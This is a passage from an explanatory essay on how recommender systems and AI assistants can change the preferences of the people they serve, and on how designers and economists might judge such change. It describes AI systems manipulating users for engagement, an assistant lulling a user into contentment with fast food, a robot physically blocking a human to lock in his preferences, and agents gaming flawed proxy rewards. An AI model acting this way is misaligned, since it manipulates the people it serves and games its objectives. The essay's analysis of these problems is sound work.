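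To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people which feed they prefer when they join a platform and ask them again a year later, even if they have left. If selection explains the pattern, people's answers will mostly stay the same, and those who liked the algorithm from the start will have become the heavy users. If heavy users' answers shift towards the algorithm, they may have acquired a taste for it or may be responding to better recommendations. Randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other would show whether the feed caused the shift, but not for which of these two reasons.

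### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps the app should ask Denise whether she wants to be someone who loves boxing. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that we can't learn whether a user welcomes a preference shift by analyzing what caused it. They criticize the methods of Carroll and colleagues and of Farquhar and colleagues for this reason.

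A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a person with a guilty pleasure likes something but wishes she didn't. People can also have preferences about their future tastes, as when someone who dislikes mushrooms would like to enjoy them. They also care about how their tastes change. Someone might be glad to discover boxing through a friend but object if an app had pushed it on her to increase her viewing time. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

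Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict a shift in a user's preferences should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they are about to see. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it told a user that she seemed to like 1970s musicals and she disagreed, it could treat her recent viewing as an anomaly.

Consent would be hard to obtain in practice. A single boxing clip barely changes Denise, so asking her before each one would be pointless. Asking her about the next nine months would require a reliable forecast of her tastes, and Carroll and colleagues' estimator has so far made such forecasts only for simulated users. Denise may also be unable to judge in January what it would be like to love boxing.

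Brown makes a similar case in terms of authenticity, which partly means acting on desires one endorses on reflection. Watch time can't reveal those desires, so Brown wants recommenders to ask about them. But a question can also create a desire. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer realizes she wants to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. A survey about Denise's deeper wishes could likewise help create the wishes it records.

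Too much control could also prevent useful discoveries. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If she had specified in advance everything she wanted, she might never have seen them. Brown suggests that platforms tell users which groups they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups watch.

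The main objection to relying on meta-preferences is that a feed could change them too. Months of videos about the discipline and courage of boxers might persuade Denise that boxing is an admirable thing to love, and she would then approve of her new taste. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get round their proposal in this way, and they don't know how easily. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. That is plausible for one lunch, but we can't infer from it what years of recommendations would do. Asking about preferences over meta-preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because a feed might influence those as well.

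### Telling the feed in words

Platforms have recently made it much easier for users to state their preferences. Ranking systems place posts on a kind of map, with similar posts close together. Instagram explains that language models can now describe regions of this map in plain words, so users can see what the system has inferred about them and correct it.

Instagram's version, called Your Algorithm, starts with a list of topics inferred from the user's recent activity. Users can add or remove topics and name things they want to see less often, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that Instagram first tested it on short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed. Because the list is based on past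 behaviour, it may lead people to approve interests that the feed helped create.

On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can post a "Dear Algo" request, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. These requests expire after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Facebook now accepts written instructions that can change recommendations within the same session.

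Not everything a user writes is meant as an instruction. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's interactions with its AI features to personalize what they see (Meta, 2025). Someone who asks Meta's chatbot about an illness may therefore affect her feed without intending to.

The controls are hardest to interpret when a user's later behaviour conflicts with her request. Meta combines written instructions with its other signals, so those signals may eventually outweigh a request. Suppose an app gives boxing a score of 9 and woodworking a score of 7, and Denise's request for less boxing lowers boxing's score to 6. Woodworking now ranks first. But the app still shows her some boxing, and each boxing video she finishes adds 0.1 to boxing's score. After she finishes eleven, boxing has a score of 7.1 and ranks first again.

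Whether the app should let this happen depends on why she watched. If boxing is a guilty pleasure, she made the request deliberately and is undoing it on impulse, so the app should keep to the request. If she has changed her mind, the app should follow her behaviour. Her viewing history could be identical in both cases. Requests that expire, like those on Threads, suit a passing interest in a news event, but someone trying to give up a guilty pleasure would have to keep renewing the request.

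Trattner argues that a request to pause or remove a topic should last for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" request could adapt to the user's behaviour. Current controls are often weaker. TikTok states that its topic settings don't remove topics entirely, and Instagram starts learning from a user's behaviour again after she resets her recommendations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend feedback controls with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

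Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether choosing "show less" makes a topic appear less often. Auditors could run both tests without deciding what a user truly wants, because they would only need to compare her feed with her request. The tests would leave out users who never make a request, and Brown notes that many users see no value in using the controls they already have.

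## Which preferences should the outcome be measured against?

An auditor can check whether a feed obeys Denise's request without deciding what she truly wants. But to judge whether nine months on the app have been good for her, someone has to choose between her January and September ratings if they really conflict. Some economists have argued that such conflicts aren't real, because people's tastes hardly change.

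### Could her tastes have stayed the same?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the appreciation of music:

M = M(t, S)

M is the amount of appreciation, t is listening time, and S is "music capital", the knowledge and skill built up by past listening. Suppose a beginner gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of Bach and an experienced listener gets 6. A unit takes the beginner 30 minutes and the experienced listener 10. As the beginner gains experience, she listens more because each unit of appreciation takes her less time, although she values appreciation no more than before.

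Harmful addictions work in reverse. Each dose of heroin reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so a user who insists on the same amount of euphoria needs more and more heroin. In this theory, advertising changes people's beliefs about how well a product will satisfy their wants, without changing the wants themselves.

On this view, Denise has always wanted something like the pleasure of watching skilled people at work. A boxing video gave her little of that pleasure in January because she couldn't follow the match, but by September she understands the footwork and the same video gives her a lot. The fall in her woodworking rating needs a separate explanation, perhaps that she has forgotten some of what she knew about joinery. One utility function then covers both months, so the gap formula can be applied again. The September feed is better if her extra enjoyment makes up for the months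 of learning.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. That is a reasonable test for a theory of what people will buy, but it is less useful for judging whether a feed has served someone well, because the theory can describe Bob's conversion in the same way, as a build-up of "conspiracy capital" that lets him get more out of each video. In their account of advertising, the knowledge that makes a product more attractive may be "real or fancied", and a false belief affects demand just as a true one does. Even if Denise has had one utility function all her life, we would still need to know whether her experience taught her something or misled her.

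### Adding tastes to the state

Engineers can also keep a single reward function by treating the user's tastes as part of the state of the world. The reward for a step then becomes

R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′)

where θ is the person's condition before the step and θ′ is her condition after it. Nothing about R itself changes over time, so standard algorithms can optimize it.

Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer can convert any problem that uses a rule to score a whole history into an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. The designer records the full history in the state and gives the system no reward until the last step, when the reward is the rule's score for that history. But the proof works equally well for rules that contradict each other, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

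Suppose a single boxing video changed Denise's tastes from her January ones to her September ones. The reward for that step could be 3, 9 or something in between, and whoever writes R has to decide. The obvious default, using her tastes at the start of each step, is real-time reward, the objective under which converting Bob is the best policy. A designer who adds θ to the state may choose that objective by accident.

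### Normative ambiguity and the reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward model normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reachable reward function. Let

EU_θ(π) = the average total reward of policy π when condition θ scores every step

The model is ambiguous if no single π maximizes EU_θ(π) for every θ that some policy could bring about.

Tastes can change without creating this problem. If Denise's September ratings were 6 for woodworking and 5 for boxing, she would still want mostly woodworking, and one feed would be best in both months. With her actual ratings, no feed is best in both. Better data wouldn't help, because the problem arises even when the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, as Carroll and colleagues assume.

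One example comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries. An AI assistant could encourage him until he tries, but once he became a poet, he would hate it.

Suppose the assistant decides once a year, for ten years, whether to encourage Derek. Encouragement makes him a poet for the following year. If the assistant stops, he returns to his old life and his old ambition. The ambitious Derek scores each year of poetry at 10, the poet scores it at −10, and both score any other year at 0. (The −10 comes from Carroll and colleagues, and the other scores are invented.) If the assistant starts in the first year and keeps going, Derek spends nine years as a poet, which total 90 for the ambitious Derek and −90 for the poet.

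The table shows what the system would do with him under each of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives. In the formulas, r_t(θ) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to step t, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The sums run over all steps, and the system maximizes their expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Plan for Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Leave him alone |
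| Myopic | r_t(θ_t), for the present step only | Either, since this year's score is the same |
| Final | Σ r_t(θ_H) | Encourage him for nine years, then stop |
| Initial | Σ r_t(θ_0) | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) · r_t(θ) | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave his tastes on their natural course | Leave him alone |
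| Privileged | Σ r_t(θ*), for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency | No single sum: EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, with no further gain that all would accept | Leave him alone |

### Judging by present or final tastes

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through each moment scores it. It works well for Derek, since the poet's nine bad years would count against the plan. But it gives the wrong answer for Bob, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it can even reject a policy that every version of a person considers best.

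For example, suppose Denise always prefers woodworking to boxing, but a single boxing video would permanently raise all her ratings by 4 points. She rates woodworking 5 and boxing 4 before the video, and 9 and 8 afterwards. Ten woodworking videos earn the app 50 points, while one boxing video followed by nine woodworking videos earns 4 + 81 = 85. The app therefore shows her the boxing video, although she would be better off with woodworking throughout by either set of ratings. This may be a good trade if the higher ratings mean that she now enjoys everything more, but she gains nothing if she only gives higher ratings for the same enjoyment.

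Myopic reward counts only the present step, so a system isn't rewarded for how its actions change people later. But as the clickbait example showed, this also leaves out later harm. Derek's assistant loses no reward this year by encouraging him, because his unhappiness starts next year.

Final reward lets people judge everything in hindsight, on the theory that they come to understand their own interests better over time. But the system can influence the preferences they judge with. Derek's assistant gets the highest score by making him write poetry for nine years and then stopping in the tenth, so that he ends up ambitious again and looks back on those years with approval. He was miserable throughout, but that doesn't lower the score because only his judgment at the end is counted.

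Carroll and colleagues also imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health will eventually make her more satisfied than encouraging better habits would. Alice ends up truly content with her fast food, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

### Judging by earlier or natural tastes

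Initial reward scores every step by the person's original tastes. A system can't raise its score by making her easier to please, but it can still have an incentive to influence her, as Derek's case shows. Poetry scores highly by his original ambition, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one, although this also gives him tastes by which his life is going badly. The plan would stay the same even if, as a poet, he scored each year at −1,000 instead of −10.

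A system that maximizes people's initial reward can also stop them from changing when they should be free to. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who likes delivering finished soups. Every onion he puts in a pot makes him like handling onions more. A robot that maximizes his initial reward would physically block him from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would help them win, because he might come to like handling onions. They call this kind of result reward lock-in. Updating the robot's model of his preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because if the robot has kept them from changing, he may report the same ones when asked.

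Natural-shift reward allows for some change by scoring each step by the tastes the person would have had by then without the system. By Denise's natural ratings from the earlier example (7 for woodworking and 5 for boxing), the January mix is worth 6.6 per video and the September mix 5.4. The app therefore gains nothing from having turned her into a boxing fan, but the reward still reflects the interest she picked up from her brother.

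This objective also fails in Derek's case and in the clickbait example. Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the objective scores every year by his ambitious preferences, and the assistant encourages him. A reader who had seen only ordinary news would never have become disillusioned, and in the earlier invented numbers she scores clickbait at 8 and news at 5. Ten pieces of clickbait are then worth 80 points and ten pieces of news 50, so the system serves clickbait every time. The actual reader becomes disillusioned after the first piece, but the objective leaves out her new preferences.

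Constrained real-time reward prevents this by allowing only policies under which the person's tastes develop exactly as they would have without the system. Among those, it picks the one she likes best as she goes along. Derek keeps his old life, and the reader gets her news. But the rule also forbids good influence, so a recommender couldn't lead anyone to a lasting love of chess. Almost any selection of videos will shift somebody's tastes a little, so a strict version might allow only the baseline feed. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it permits only doing nothing.

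### One trusted judge, or a veto for all of them

A designer could instead decide which preferences are the right ones and use them throughout. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. Philosophers have proposed candidates, such as the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed, impartial and calm. No actual person is ever in that condition, so a designer can't learn these preferences by asking someone. Roderick Firth, who developed one version of the idea in 1952, said the ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

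There may be no right answer to discover. Brown describes a philosophical tradition, associated with Nietzsche, according to which people create their deepest desires over a lifetime instead of finding them by looking inward. Brown thinks this goes too far, because someone choosing who to become still needs to understand what suits her. But to the extent that the tradition is right, Denise partly made the person she is in September, and the app has no earlier or truer set of ratings to consult. A designer who does pick a judge can also pick badly, as when trusting Derek's ambition leads the assistant to make him a poet.

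Carroll and colleagues' own proposal gives every possible version of the person a veto. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version considers it at least as good as doing nothing. The system then picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy would be better for one version and at least as good for the rest.

The proposal resembles one made in a debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could change her judgement, and that a legitimate nudge needs her approval both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions.

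Suppose doing nothing means keeping Denise on her January mix. Replacing one woodworking video in ten with boxing lowers the value of the feed by half a point per video by her January tastes and raises it by half a point by her September tastes. The test therefore rejects every change in the mix, in either direction. But if the app kept the mix and chose better-made videos, the feed might improve by both sets of tastes. So a recommender could still do something useful under this test, even for someone with conflicting tastes.

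But the rule is very cautious. Derek's assistant leaves him alone, and Diana's trainer does the same, although many people would want her to get the nudge. The rule also gives a veto to every version of a person that some policy could produce, including versions that will never exist. If a manipulative enough feed could turn Denise into someone who dislikes well-made videos, that hypothetical Denise could block the improvement that both other versions of her want.

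Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will work well in every case. Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers, so an objective that uses only those numbers must treat them alike. A designer could choose a suitable objective for each case separately, but a social media feed has to handle both kinds of case at once, and its designer doesn't know which is which.

### What would have happened without the recommender

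Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability all compare the system with doing nothing, so a designer who uses any of them has to define what doing nothing means for a recommender. Researchers who study how platforms amplify content have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that these researchers have used, including a feed with the newest posts first, a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all.

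The choice of baseline can change the size of the induced shift. Denise rates boxing 9 in September. Suppose she would have rated it 5 if she had never joined the app, 7 after months of random videos from a catalogue full of boxing, and 8 with a chronological feed that included a boxing channel she followed. The induced shift is then 4, 2 or 1, depending on which of these is the baseline.

Denise had tastes before she joined, but a twenty-year-old who has found most of her music, hobbies and friends through recommenders since childhood has no earlier adult tastes to use. Had she grown up without them, she might have different friends, knowledge and work, and it isn't clear why that hypothetical person's ratings should decide what the actual twenty-year-old sees. Switching off the recommender now wouldn't turn her into that person. On X, people kept the accounts they had followed while using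 the algorithm, so the algorithm still influenced their chronological feeds.

A random feed depends on what is in the catalogue, so it isn't neutral even though nobody selects the items. Creators make more of whatever earlier rankings rewarded. If six of every ten videos on the app are about boxing as a result, a random feed will be mostly boxing. Random videos can also change people's tastes, as they did in the simulations of mere exposure. And since random selection serves people poorly, some would stop watching, which would change their tastes too.

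Carroll and colleagues defend the baseline as a tool for theory. Some of their definitions, including that of influence, assume that a policy of inaction exists. They believe this assumption still helps in analysing what AI systems do, and they argue that designers should be more careful about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define. They add that leaving influence out of a model doesn't stop the system from influencing people. These are good reasons to keep the concept, but a company can't use them to choose between baselines when a feed looks harmless against one and manipulative against another.

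If the company is choosing between two rankings, it can compare how people's tastes develop under each, without needing a natural baseline. It will still have to decide which resulting tastes are better.

### Welfare when the measuring rod moves

Economists studied this problem long before recommenders existed. According to Carroll and colleagues, John Harsanyi was the first to examine it in depth, in a 1953 paper on welfare with variable tastes. He based welfare on what people say they prefer and had to assume that we can compare a person's satisfaction before her tastes change with her satisfaction afterwards. For Denise, this means assuming that an 8 in September represents more satisfaction than a 7 in January.

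Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, tried to do without that assumption. He calls preferences the measuring rod of economic welfare and asks how economists can use a rod that changes along with what it measures. In his model, a person's utility is U(x; q), where x is her current consumption and q summarizes her past consumption. He compares utilities only when q is the same, because utilities calculated with different q represent different preferences and have no common scale.

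He then assumes that preferences are adaptive, meaning that people tend to value a situation more once they are used to it. More precisely, if someone who is used to situation y prefers x to y, she will still prefer x to y once she is used to x. Denise fits this pattern because each month she prefers the feed she is used to.

His main idea is the improvement path, a series of changes in which the person never finds her situation worse than it was just before, judged by her tastes at the time. He proves that if preferences are adaptive and meet some technical conditions, an improvement path never leads back to where it began. Economists can then rank one situation above another if an improvement path leads to it from the other, even though the person's tastes change on the way.

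In January, swapping a woodworking video for a boxing video leaves Denise 5 points worse off by her tastes at the time. The first step towards the September feed is therefore not an improvement by this standard, unless the app makes up for it with something else she wants, such as fewer adverts. Bob's conversion also fails, because he hates the conspiracy content at first.

However, the test depends only on how each step feels when the person takes it. A feed that introduced boxing so gradually that Denise welcomed every change would pass, whatever she ended up wanting. Diana's nudge would fail because she dislikes it at first.

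The ranking also depends on preferences being adaptive. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that improvement paths are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. Someone who quickly tires of whatever she has could go from woodworking to boxing to baking and back to woodworking, and welcome each change. Some users of short-video apps may be like this. In the comics experiment, occasional readers gave higher ratings when the genres alternated. We could avoid the circle by assuming such people have a fixed taste for variety, but then we would be scoring whole sequences of videos instead of individual feeds.

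The social theorist Jon Elster was more suspicious of adaptation. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that he is describing much the same phenomenon, but he uses it to make welfare comparisons possible. Elster saw it as a reason to doubt those comparisons, because people who have adjusted their wants to a narrow set of options may say they are satisfied whatever the options are. If the app never shows Denise a baking video and she comes to believe that she never cared for baking, her contentment is weak evidence that the feed suits her.

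### Averaging over past and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that someone facing a choice that will change her values should take a weighted average of what her different selves want. Suppose Denise gives her January tastes a weight of w and her September tastes a weight of 1 − w. Then

Value of the January feed = 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w

Value of the September feed = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

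The September feed is better if w is below one half, and the January feed is better if w is above it. With equal weights, both are worth 6. At any other weight the average favors one feed, but for Denise the whole dispute was about how much each set of tastes should count. The penalty in the 2022 simulations involved a similar choice, since it gave equal weight to a user's current, initial and natural tastes.

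Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward but raise two further problems. If a person sets new weights at each decision, she may keep abandoning her plans. In January, Denise might plan a year of woodworking with a little boxing, then reweigh in June and drop the plan. The weights could also count the same judgment twice. The original Bob's low score for conspiracy content may already reflect his view that a happy conspiracy theorist's opinion should matter little, so giving that future self a low weight would count this view again.

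Other philosophers doubt that any such calculation can justify a choice that changes the chooser. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that a big decision of this kind changes the standards a person would use to judge whether it was rational. Paul has made a similar argument, and Pettigrew's reply did not convince her.

In a 1986 book on well-being, James Griffin criticized the whole practice of adding up welfare over time, which all eight objectives do in some form. If Derek wrote one great poem in his ninth year of misery, he might reasonably think that it changed the value of the previous eight years, but a sum of yearly scores would not reflect that judgment.

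### Capping influence with a budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far a system may move people's preferences. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often welcome, and that giving every version of a person a veto would often lead a system to do nothing. Their measure of influence at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average preferences at t under the system, average preferences at t under a baseline)

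where d is some measure of distance. They set two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the total influence budget. If the system stays within both limits, it may change the person in any direction.

Suppose the app raises Denise's rating for boxing 4 points above the baseline. If this happens in the first of nine months and lasts, it uses 36 points of the budget, but if it happens only in the ninth month, it uses 4. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes most, including a lasting love of chess.

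Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline, regardless of how quickly she moved. If δ_max is 1, the app may move Denise's rating by a full point overnight, but not by a tenth of a point a month for a year. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

Using averages also misses changes that cancel out. An app that was equally likely to raise her rating for boxing by 4 points or lower it by 4 would leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging those distances would fix this.

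The budget doesn't remove the need for reference preferences either. It needs a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran say should depend on the setting. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor. They also leave the distance measure and the size of the budget open. The system still needs an objective within the limits, so they have it maximize an estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being", subject to further conditions, including that she doesn't reject the outcome at the end. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is close to a privileged reward with a check by final tastes.

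A cap on how far the app may move a user's ratings could still make the choice of reference less important. Suppose the app may not move any of Denise's ratings more than 1 point from the baseline. The average value of any feed then differs by at most 1 point between her current tastes and her baseline tastes. If the app picks the best feed by her current tastes, that feed is at most 2 points per video worse than the best possible feed, judged by her baseline tastes. Without a cap, her rating for boxing moved 4 points from the baseline. If that was the largest change in any of her ratings, the same reasoning limits the loss only to 8 points per video, which is very little protection on a ten-point scale.

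To enforce a cap, a platform would need to know how people's preferences differ from the baseline, and researchers have so far tested the available estimator only on simulated users. A cap is also only as protective as its baseline. Someone already addicted to gambling videos might need a large change, which a tight limit around a do-nothing baseline would prevent. Kanwal and Tran accept that such a baseline is not enough in cases of addiction, discrimination or violence.

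## Measuring a gap without a fixed true reward

A company can limit how much a feed changes what its users want and still not know whether the feed serves them well. To find out, it has to compare its metric with the users' interests, which requires deciding whose preferences represent those interests. Most experiments on bad metrics avoid that decision because the experimenters write the true reward themselves and keep it fixed.

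### What fixed-reward testbeds have found

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for the true rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy.

In one traffic task, an agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward penalizes long commutes and hard acceleration, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose because more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

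The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell suddenly when agents passed a certain size and switched strategies. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so a strong correlation did not guarantee that the proxy was safe to optimize.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same problem in language models. Companies often train these models on scores from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Since human choices are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxies on its choices. They then generated n responses to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The gain in gold score followed

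R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the model's output from where it started (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The gain rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

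More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40 percent over that 500-fold range. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

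### One evaluator for every date

These experiments all assume that the same function scores every outcome, whatever the system does and whenever the scoring happens. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same assumption when it writes the true objective as r*(x, y), where x is the prompt or situation and y is the system's output. The formula has no term for who is judging or when.

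That is reasonable for studying how a proxy fails, but it excludes three things that matter for recommenders:

- A policy that changes its own evaluator. Nothing a language model writes can alter the gold model that scores it, whereas a feed can alter the person who rates it.
- Disagreement between evaluators over time. The gold model gives the same response the same score at the beginning and end of training, but Denise's ratings in January and September conflict.
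- A gap that closes because the user has changed. In a fixed-reward testbed, the gap can shrink only if the policy improves.

Suppose the drivers stuck on the ramp started listening to podcasts and stopped minding the wait. A survey would show the gap closing, even though they waited just as long. The traffic simulation can't produce this result because its true reward depends on the commute, not on how drivers feel about it.

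### Ten slots, three answers

Suppose Omar uses an app whose feed has ten slots. At first it shows him 8 news items and 2 entertainment clips. A year later it shows 2 news items and 8 clips. Over that year, the value he places on a news item falls from 3 to 1, and the value he places on a clip rises from 1 to 4.

| Values used for scoring | Old feed | New feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initial values | 26 | 14 | −12 |
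| His final values | 16 | 34 | +18 |
| The values he held at each date | 26 | 34 | +8 |

The feed became worse by his initial values and better by his final ones. A company that surveyed him at both dates would find the 8-point rise in the last row, which has two parts:

34 − 26 = (14 − 26) + (34 − 14) = −12 + 20

The new feed scores 12 points lower than the old one by the values he started with. It scores 20 points higher by his new values than by his original ones.

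The last row also depends on a point meaning the same thing at both dates. Suppose Omar had become stricter with his marks, and his final values were 0.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 4. He would still rank every possible feed in the same order, with the new feed beating the old one by 17 to 8. But the score would now fall from 26 at the first date to 17 at the second, so a survey that had shown improvement would show decline. Each comparison in the first two rows uses one set of values throughout, so its direction doesn't depend on how strict he is.

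### How economists measure inflation when tastes change

Statistical agencies have a similar problem. A cost-of-living index compares what a person must spend at new and old prices to reach the same standard of living:

Index = C(new prices, u, tastes) / C(old prices, u, tastes)

C is the least spending needed to reach standard of living u. The numerator and denominator use the same tastes, so if tastes have changed, someone has to choose whether to use the old or the new ones.

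Suppose the price of tea halves and the price of coffee doubles. A shopper who used to spend 80 percent of her drinks budget on tea and 20 percent on coffee now does the reverse. Assume that prices don't affect these shares, so the switch comes entirely from a change in her tastes. Her cost of living has fallen by 34 percent if judged by her old tastes, risen by 52 percent if judged by her new ones, and stayed the same if judged by tastes halfway between.

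Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell analysed this problem in an essay first published in 1968. Economists had wanted to know what it would cost today to make someone as well off as he was yesterday. According to *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement* (Martin, 2020), Fisher and Shell objected that if his tastes have changed, any answer requires an "arbitrary intertemporal weighting of utilities." They proposed working out how well off someone with today's tastes would have been with yesterday's budget and prices, then calculating what it would cost to make him that well off now. They preferred today's tastes because yesterday's are obsolete for setting policy.

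The choice of which tastes to use can matter in practice. Using supermarket data on food and drink, Martin found that inflation measured by current tastes exceeded inflation measured by earlier tastes by an average of 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points a year, depending on the category. The official US chained price index approximates a third option, an index based on average tastes. For Omar, average tastes would value news at 2 and clips at 2.5, and the feed would improve from 21 to 24.

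In 1989 Bert Balk suggested holding a basket of goods fixed and calculating how much a person must spend, under each set of tastes, to be as well off as she would be with that basket. But the choice of basket determines in advance whether a change in tastes appears to raise or lower the cost of living. The basket she bought last year was the cheapest way to reach that standard by last year's tastes. By this year's tastes, another basket may be just as good and cost less, so if last year's basket is the fixed one, the change in tastes can only lower the cost. By the same reasoning, if this year's basket is the fixed one, the change can only raise it.

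In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2021) use final preferences, as Fisher and Shell did, arguing that these are more relevant to policy. By the standard measure, American productivity grew by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014. They calculate that it grew by only 47 percent by their measure, assuming that spending shifted towards industries with slow productivity growth only because incomes rose and tastes changed. They say their methods would also work with initial preferences.

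Stephen Redding and David Weinstein wanted the index to include the effect of changing tastes on welfare. This required comparing how well off a person is under two different sets of tastes. Shopping records can't show this, because someone who came to enjoy everything twice as much might buy exactly the same things. Redding and Weinstein therefore assumed that a certain average of people's tastes for all goods stays constant.

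Kurtzon (2022), in *The Problem with Normalizing Preferences that Change in a Cost-of-Living Index*, tried other averages that fit the same American shopping data equally well. For the year to the end of 2008, a standard index showed prices rising by 6.1 percent, while the alternatives ranged from a fall of 6.9 percent to a rise of 7.7 percent. The last row of Omar's table has the same weakness, because we can't tell from his choices whether his 4 for a clip this year means more enjoyment than his 3 for news last year.

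Economists can make their comparisons consistent by choosing a convention, but that doesn't establish which tastes ought to count. Using final tastes is also riskier for recommenders than for price indices. Baqaee and Burstein treat tastes as depending on things the shopper doesn't choose, such as age or exposure to fads. A statistical agency doesn't influence those tastes to get a better inflation figure, but a recommender scored only by Omar's final values would gain from changing them.

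### Report the gap as a range

An auditor could instead calculate the gap under several reference preferences and publish all the results. For each set of values θ,

Gap(θ) = value by θ of the best available feed − value by θ of the feed the metric selected

Suppose Omar's app can choose only between the old and new feeds, and it picks the new one based on its engagement metric. By his initial values, the old feed is worth 26 and the new one 14, so the gap is 12. By his final values, both are worth 34, so the gap is 0. Suppose also that similar people who kept the old feed ended the year valuing news at 2.5 and clips at 2. By their values, the old feed is worth 24 and the new one 21, so the gap is 3. The auditor would report a gap of 0 to 12 and list the gap for each reference.

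To measure the gap, the auditor needs people to rate a set of items before they start using the feed and rate the same items again later. The auditor also needs ratings from a comparison group. The items should include some that the feed would not have shown them, because otherwise the auditor can't tell how much better another feed might have been.

Even perfect data would leave Omar's range at 0 to 12, whereas a confidence interval gets narrower with more data. Adding another reference can only widen the range or leave it the same. A company could make the range look narrower by leaving out a reference that would widen it, so the auditor should publish the list of references before collecting data. The ends of the range are also in different units, because a point by Omar's initial values may not equal a point by his final ones. It would be a mistake to treat the midpoint as the best estimate.

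Initial ratings also have problems. Omar can't rate a genre that doesn't exist yet. The auditor could first show him a varied sample to help him discover his existing tastes, as in the proposed boxing experiment, but that would give him some of the exposure the auditor wants to study.

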